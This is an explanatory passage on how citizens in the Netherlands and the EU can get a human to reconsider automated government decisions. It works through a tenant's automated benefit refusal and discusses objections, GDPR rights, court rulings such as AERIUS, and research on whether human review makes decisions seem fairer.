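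The faulty rule will also have given some people too much, because their income had risen since their last tax record. The office should use their correct income from now on, since equal treatment does not oblige it to repeat a mistake in someone's favour. But to reclaim money they have already spent, the office would need a legal basis, and would have to hear each person and consider whether they could have known the payment was wrong.

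Agencies should also tell caseworkers what happened as a result of the deviations they recorded. A caseworker who repeatedly enters "outdated income" as the reason and gets no answer may stop recording it.

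## How can a citizen get a human to reconsider a decision?

Suppose the tenant received an automatic refusal and no caseworker had seen her file. If the housing office falls under Dutch law, she has six ways to get a person to look at the decision.

| Route | What it can change | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with an official | An obvious mistake, if the official may correct it | Extend the deadline for objecting |
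| Correction of data | A wrong entry in a register | Help if the entry is correct but answers the wrong question |
| Request for human intervention under the GDPR | A fully automated decision, if the person who examines it agrees | Guarantee a hearing |
| Objection | The whole decision | Change the statute or other people's decisions |
| Ombudsman | The way an office treats people | Overturn the decision |
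| Court | An unlawful decision | Directly review the choice to use an algorithm |

The quickest route is to call the office. If the official who answers is allowed to change an income figure, the call could solve the problem in ten minutes. But some officials can only read out what is on their screen. To deal with such problems, the advisory division of the Raad van State (2018), in its study of digital government, wanted to develop a right of access to the government and meaningful contact with it as a new principle of good administration. A telephone call also does not extend the six weeks the tenant has to object, so she should send a short written objection even if an official promises to fix the problem. She can withdraw it later.

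Under the GDPR, people can have inaccurate personal data corrected. This would not help the tenant, whose tax record is correct for last year. Even when a record is wrong, getting it corrected can be hard. The Raad van State recounts the case of Harold, who reported the theft of his driving licence. Someone then used it to register 140 cars in his name, and he faced €11,000 in fines for offences committed with them. He spent eighteen days in prison and lost his job. The vehicle authority took sixteen years to remove the cars from his name. An organisation that corrects data must normally inform everyone who received the wrong version, but the Raad van State found that government systems were never built to correct mistakes in individual cases.

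Because her refusal was fully automated, the tenant can also ask for human intervention, one of the safeguards that accompany Article 22 of the GDPR. The office must usually answer within a month, but the regulation does not require a hearing or specify which documents the official must read. The office might reply in one line that a member of staff has checked the decision and found it correct.

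An objection gives her stronger rights. It is free, and the office must reconsider the whole decision and replace it if necessary. However, an objection does not normally suspend the decision, and suspending a refusal would not give her money for rent. If she cannot wait, she can ask a judge for a temporary measure.

An ombudsman can investigate how an office behaved and recommend a solution, as in the case of the glazier who paid three times for his parking exemptions. But the authority does not have to follow the recommendation, and the Dutch National Ombudsman normally does not investigate while the citizen can still object or go to court.

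A court can annul the refusal. It can also grant the benefit itself if the law leaves only one possible outcome, as it does for the tenant. Going to court can take a long time. In the dispute about a Dutch road tunnel discussed below, the Raad van State held a hearing in December 2016, paused the case because of related proceedings and ruled in July 2018.

### What makes the second look independent?

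An objection helps only if the person who handles it could reach a different answer. The Awb therefore bars an official who took a decision on the authority's behalf from also deciding on the objection. It also normally requires someone who was not involved in preparing the decision to lead the hearing.

These rules do little for the tenant, because no official made the first decision. Any caseworker therefore counts as new to the case, even one who retrieves the same tax record showing €32,000 and rejects the objection. For an automatic decision, it matters more that the reviewer uses other evidence, such as payslips, and looks at the system's figure last, as in a good prior review.

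A hearing can bring out facts that are missing from both the form and the objection. For example, the tenant may have written only that the amount is "wrong", and an official who asks what she means will learn about her hours. The Awb lets an office skip the hearing if an objection is manifestly unfounded, but an official who checks only whether the system copied the tax record correctly may reach that conclusion too soon.

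The reviewer also needs the power to replace the decision. If she can only send the case back to the system that refused it, the citizen will get the same refusal again.

*Advies van een deskundige of algoritme?* (van Amerongen and Schuurmans, 2019) explains that municipalities first value homes for tax with software that compares each home with recent sales in the municipality. If the owner goes to court, the municipality usually switches methods and hires a valuer to write a new report, and the dispute then concerns that report.

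This makes the second valuation independent of the first, but not necessarily better. The valuer typically relies on three comparable homes, which he may have chosen to support the municipality's figure, whereas the software draws on many more sales. Van Amerongen and Schuurmans also object that the practice gives the municipality less reason to improve its software. A new assessment should therefore include an explanation of why it differs from the first, so that the office can find out which was wrong.

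### The Council of State's advice of 2018

The Raad van State's advisers recommended that a human reconsider an automated decision when a citizen files an objection. They wanted an official to weigh the substance of the individual case, rather than automate the review or limit it to legal formalities.

They thought the existing principles of good administration could protect citizens if public bodies interpreted the duty of care and the duty to give reasons more strictly, and they did not ask for new digital rights. The duty of care would require a body to take generous account of a person's circumstances and to be able to depart from its decision rules, data files and registers to prevent an evident injustice. Its reasons would have to be clear to a layperson, because someone who does not know what a decision rests on cannot ask for a correction or an exception.

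The advisers recognized that officials might use this freedom arbitrarily. They replied that a decision rule is only a translation of the law, so an official who has good grounds for translating it differently does not necessarily break the law. This argument is convincing in the tenant's case, but it does not help someone when the harsh result comes from the statute itself.

The Raad van State considered other solutions, such as giving the final decision-maker power over the bodies that supply its data. It feared this would require a complicated redistribution of powers and might not help the person concerned.

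It also suggested criteria for decisions that no system should take alone. These could cover decisions that seriously affect a person's body, privacy or family life, and irreversible ones with severe financial consequences. For other decisions, it accepted that an agency taking hundreds of thousands a month might be unable to consider individual circumstances every time. This makes the quality of the review on objection more important.

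### The information a challenge needs

The tenant can object effectively only if she knows that the office used last year's income. Dutch courts developed their rules on such information in disputes about AERIUS, the nitrogen program.

The 2017 ruling arose from an environmental group's challenge to a province's permits for livestock farms. The law required the province to use the program AERIUS. The Raad van State (2017) found that the group could not properly check the program's results, even though anyone could use it free of charge and the government had published 190 factsheets about it. Van Amerongen and Schuurmans trace the reasoning to equality of arms, the principle that both sides in a dispute must have a fair chance to make their case. The responsible ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions used, including an average economic growth of 2.5 per cent, which someone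 can dispute without any knowledge of programming.

The 2018 ruling concerned the Blankenburg tunnel near Rotterdam. The authority had to supply case data, including traffic volumes, congestion and the speed limit, without being asked. It had to supply standard data, such as maps and fixed calculation modules, only if people said in good time which they needed. This spares the authority a great deal of work, but a newcomer may not know what to ask for.

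The Dutch Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to home valuations in August 2018. An owner had asked how the software calculated the value of the land under the home and under the comparison homes. The municipality replied that extracting this information was technically impossible. An appeal court rejected that excuse because a municipality must organise its records so that it can retrieve the components of a valuation. The Supreme Court held that the owner was entitled to inspect the figures.

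In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on explanations under the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to process her data and reach the result. Giving her a complicated formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step if she cannot understand it. Telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different may be enough.

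If the credit agency considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not contain a general rule that exempts such information from disclosure.

An explanation of this kind would be very useful to the tenant. The office could write: "We used your income of €32,000 from last year. You would have received the benefit if your income had been below €26,000." But the right applies when someone asks for access to her data, and the office generally has a month to reply. If the tenant waits three weeks before asking, she may receive the answer after the deadline for her objection.

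Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses a high-risk system. The right covers most uses listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so a welfare applicant could use it if an official had followed a model's recommendation.

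Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it probably would not cover the tenant's rule-based refusal. Because the high-risk rules have been delayed, other applicants may also have little use for it before December 2027.

Neither the AERIUS rulings nor the European rights guarantee a better decision. De Poorter and Goossens (2019), in *Effectieve rechtsbescherming bij algoritmische besluitvorming in het bestuursrecht*, warn that it may be an illusion to expect better decisions from a right to information. The tenant needs a single figure and a threshold, but a person scored by a complex model may receive a correct explanation and still be unable to tell whether the score was reasonable.

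### How courts examine an algorithm and an expert

Public bodies relied on experts long before they used algorithms, and courts know how to review expert advice. In the Netherlands, a public body must verify that the expert was impartial, competent and careful and, to some extent, that the conclusions are sound. De Poorter and Goossens argue that the body should verify an algorithm in a similar way. Where the law gives the body discretion, the body must also be able to deviate from the algorithm's result.

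Van Amerongen and Schuurmans compared how Dutch judges treat advice from a person and results from a system. Judges look mainly at who the adviser is and how they worked, whereas for a system's result they look at whether the parties can follow and check it.

Judges also accept some things from a person, such as intuition, that they would probably not accept from software. If a new zoning plan lowers the value of a house, for example, an expert estimates the loss. Two experts can arrive at very different amounts, partly because they may choose different methods. Van Amerongen and Schuurmans note that the Raad van State allows experts to use their knowledge, experience and intuition, provided that their reasoning is clear and the estimate stays within a certain range.

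The Dutch employee insurance agency, UWV, uses both human experts and a computer system to assess claims for disability benefits. A doctor records a person's limitations in the system, which selects jobs that the person might still be able to do. A labour expert then checks the selection. In 2004 the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for social security, accepted such a system in principle but found the first version too hard to check. UWV had to change it, for example by marking jobs that might be too demanding for the claimant. The tribunal has refused to give claimants access to the system itself or to all its data, because the experts remain responsible for the conclusion.

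This division of work is sensible if the experts check the jobs the program selects. A claimant then doesn't need to understand the program to dispute whether she can stand for six hours a day. But if the labour expert just copies the selection, the court is reviewing a justification that somebody added afterwards.

Judges have more difficulty when the decision follows directly from a model. De Poorter and Goossens point out that reviewing such a decision soon amounts to reviewing the model, and one case is seldom enough to judge a model by. If a model wrongly predicts that a man will break the rules, the mistake could be one of the few that any good model makes, or one of thousands. Van Amerongen and Schuurmans suggest that the authority disclose how it tested the model's accuracy. This would help a judge decide whether the authority acted carefully in relying on the model, although a low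 error rate would not show that the decision about this man was right.

### Who has to prove the mistake?

Under Dutch law, benefit applicants must generally supply the facts that show they are entitled, while an authority that imposes a fine must prove the offence. Automation can blur this difference. The Raad van State's advisers observed that when a system makes a mistake, the citizen in effect has to "prove his innocence", as people did in Robodebt.

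A court lets an authority rely on sound expert advice unless there are concrete reasons to doubt that it is correct or complete, so the citizen does not have to prove the advice wrong. If the same rule applied to the tenant, two payslips showing €1,330 a month would be enough to raise doubt. The office would then have to find out what she earns rather than just citing the tax record again.

Raising doubt can still be difficult if it requires another expert. Before Dutch officials interview an asylum seeker, medical staff advise on whether health problems could affect the person's account. An applicant could challenge the content of that advice only with a report from another expert. But until 2018 the Raad van State allowed the government to disregard reports by iMMO, an institute whose doctors examine asylum seekers, because they did so some time after the interviews. Applicants therefore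 found it almost impossible to prove the advice wrong.

The judges changed their position in June 2018. If an iMMO report meets certain conditions and concludes that psychological problems very probably affected someone's account, the government must consult a medical expert or explain why it does not.

The same approach would suit learned models. A citizen has no access to the training data and can hardly pay for a statistical study. If he can show something specific that does not fit, such as irregular earnings that are normal in his profession, the authority, which has more information, should have to justify the result.

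### Does a human make the decision seem fairer?

People may value a human decision even if the outcome is the same. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied this with an example based on a system Amsterdam had proposed to detect illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who let their homes to tourists, then ran an online experiment with 223 participants.

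Each participant read one of eight versions of a story about a property owner. In half of them, an AI system decided whether to send the owner a first warning. In the others, the system flagged the property, and a civil servant evaluated its output and decided. The versions also differed in whether the system used fixed rules or calculated a probability, and in whether its data came from a public register or from cameras. The experiment did not vary the civil servant's characteristics, such as experience or independence.

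Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity on scales from −3 to 3, and the fairness of the process on a seven-point scale. They considered the civil servant with the system more able and more benevolent than the system alone. They also rated the combination higher on integrity, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Average benevolence ratings were negative in both cases, at −0.49 with a civil servant and −1.68 without one.

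People also rated the process with a civil servant about 1.25 points fairer. This seemed to depend on how they saw the decision-maker. When perceived ability, integrity and benevolence were considered together, each additional point of ability went with 0.42 points more fairness and each point of integrity with 0.63, while benevolence made no significant difference. Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a clear effect of its own on integrity.

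Earlier studies found no significant difference between a fully automated system and one that a human only supervised. Yurrita and colleagues think their result may differ because the civil servant in their study made the final decision. If so, people may care what the human does, not only whether one is involved.

The participants judged a story about a first decision in someone else's case, so the experiment cannot show how the tenant would feel about an official who reconsiders her refusal. They also had to take the civil servant's evaluation on trust. An office could probably make its decisions seem fairer by describing a careful review that hardly takes place, so satisfaction is not good evidence that the review works.

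### Is review on request enough?

People in the Netherlands lodge far more objections than the administrative courts handle cases, so most disputes end before they reach a judge. Some people get what they wanted, others accept the explanation, and some give up. The figures don't show how common each outcome is, so they don't establish that the right to object makes it safe for an office to automate its decisions.

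The share of objections that succeed is also a poor measure of how many decisions are wrong. Suppose the housing office refuses 6,000 applications a year, 450 of them (7.5 per cent) wrongly. If 200 people object and 90 of them win, the success rate is 45 per cent. If the office counted only those 90 cases as mistakes, it would put its error rate at 1.5 per cent and overlook the other 360 people who remain without a benefit to which they are entitled.

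Michigan offers real evidence of this problem, since the state later reversed most of the computer's fraud findings that people had not appealed.

Some groups are also less likely to object than others. Suppose that half of the 450 wrongly refused applicants are used to dealing with official letters, and 72 of these 225 object successfully, while only 18 of the other 225 do. The algorithm made the same number of mistakes in both groups, but human reconsideration creates a difference between them, leaving 153 mistakes in the first group and 207 in the second.

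The Raad van State expected the threshold to be highest for the least capable citizens, who may not recognise a problem or manage to act on it. But even an educated person may be unable to deal with a complicated letter while going through a divorce or soon after losing a relative. The same could be true of a tenant who has just lost half her income.

An applicant may miss the six-week deadline for objecting if a refusal arrives only on the government's message site. In 2017 the National Ombudsman found that about 17 per cent of activated accounts on the site had no email address attached, so their owners received no alert about new letters. One in five Dutch people had not visited their account for more than a year.

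An authority may wait for people to complain even when it knows about a mistake. After Dutch speeding fines for cars with bicycle racks turned out to be wrong, the responsible minister saw no way to correct them on his own initiative, so drivers had to appeal. This left drivers who had trusted the fine and paid it worse off than those who had contested it.

The advisers therefore recommended that public bodies investigate, without being asked, whether an objection points to a problem that affects more people, and suggested making this a legal duty. After the tenant's objection, the housing office would then have to look for other applicants whose wages had recently fallen. But such an investigation can begin only after someone objects, and a mistake may mainly affect people who never do, so an office also needs random samples, which the advisers mention as another source of warnings.
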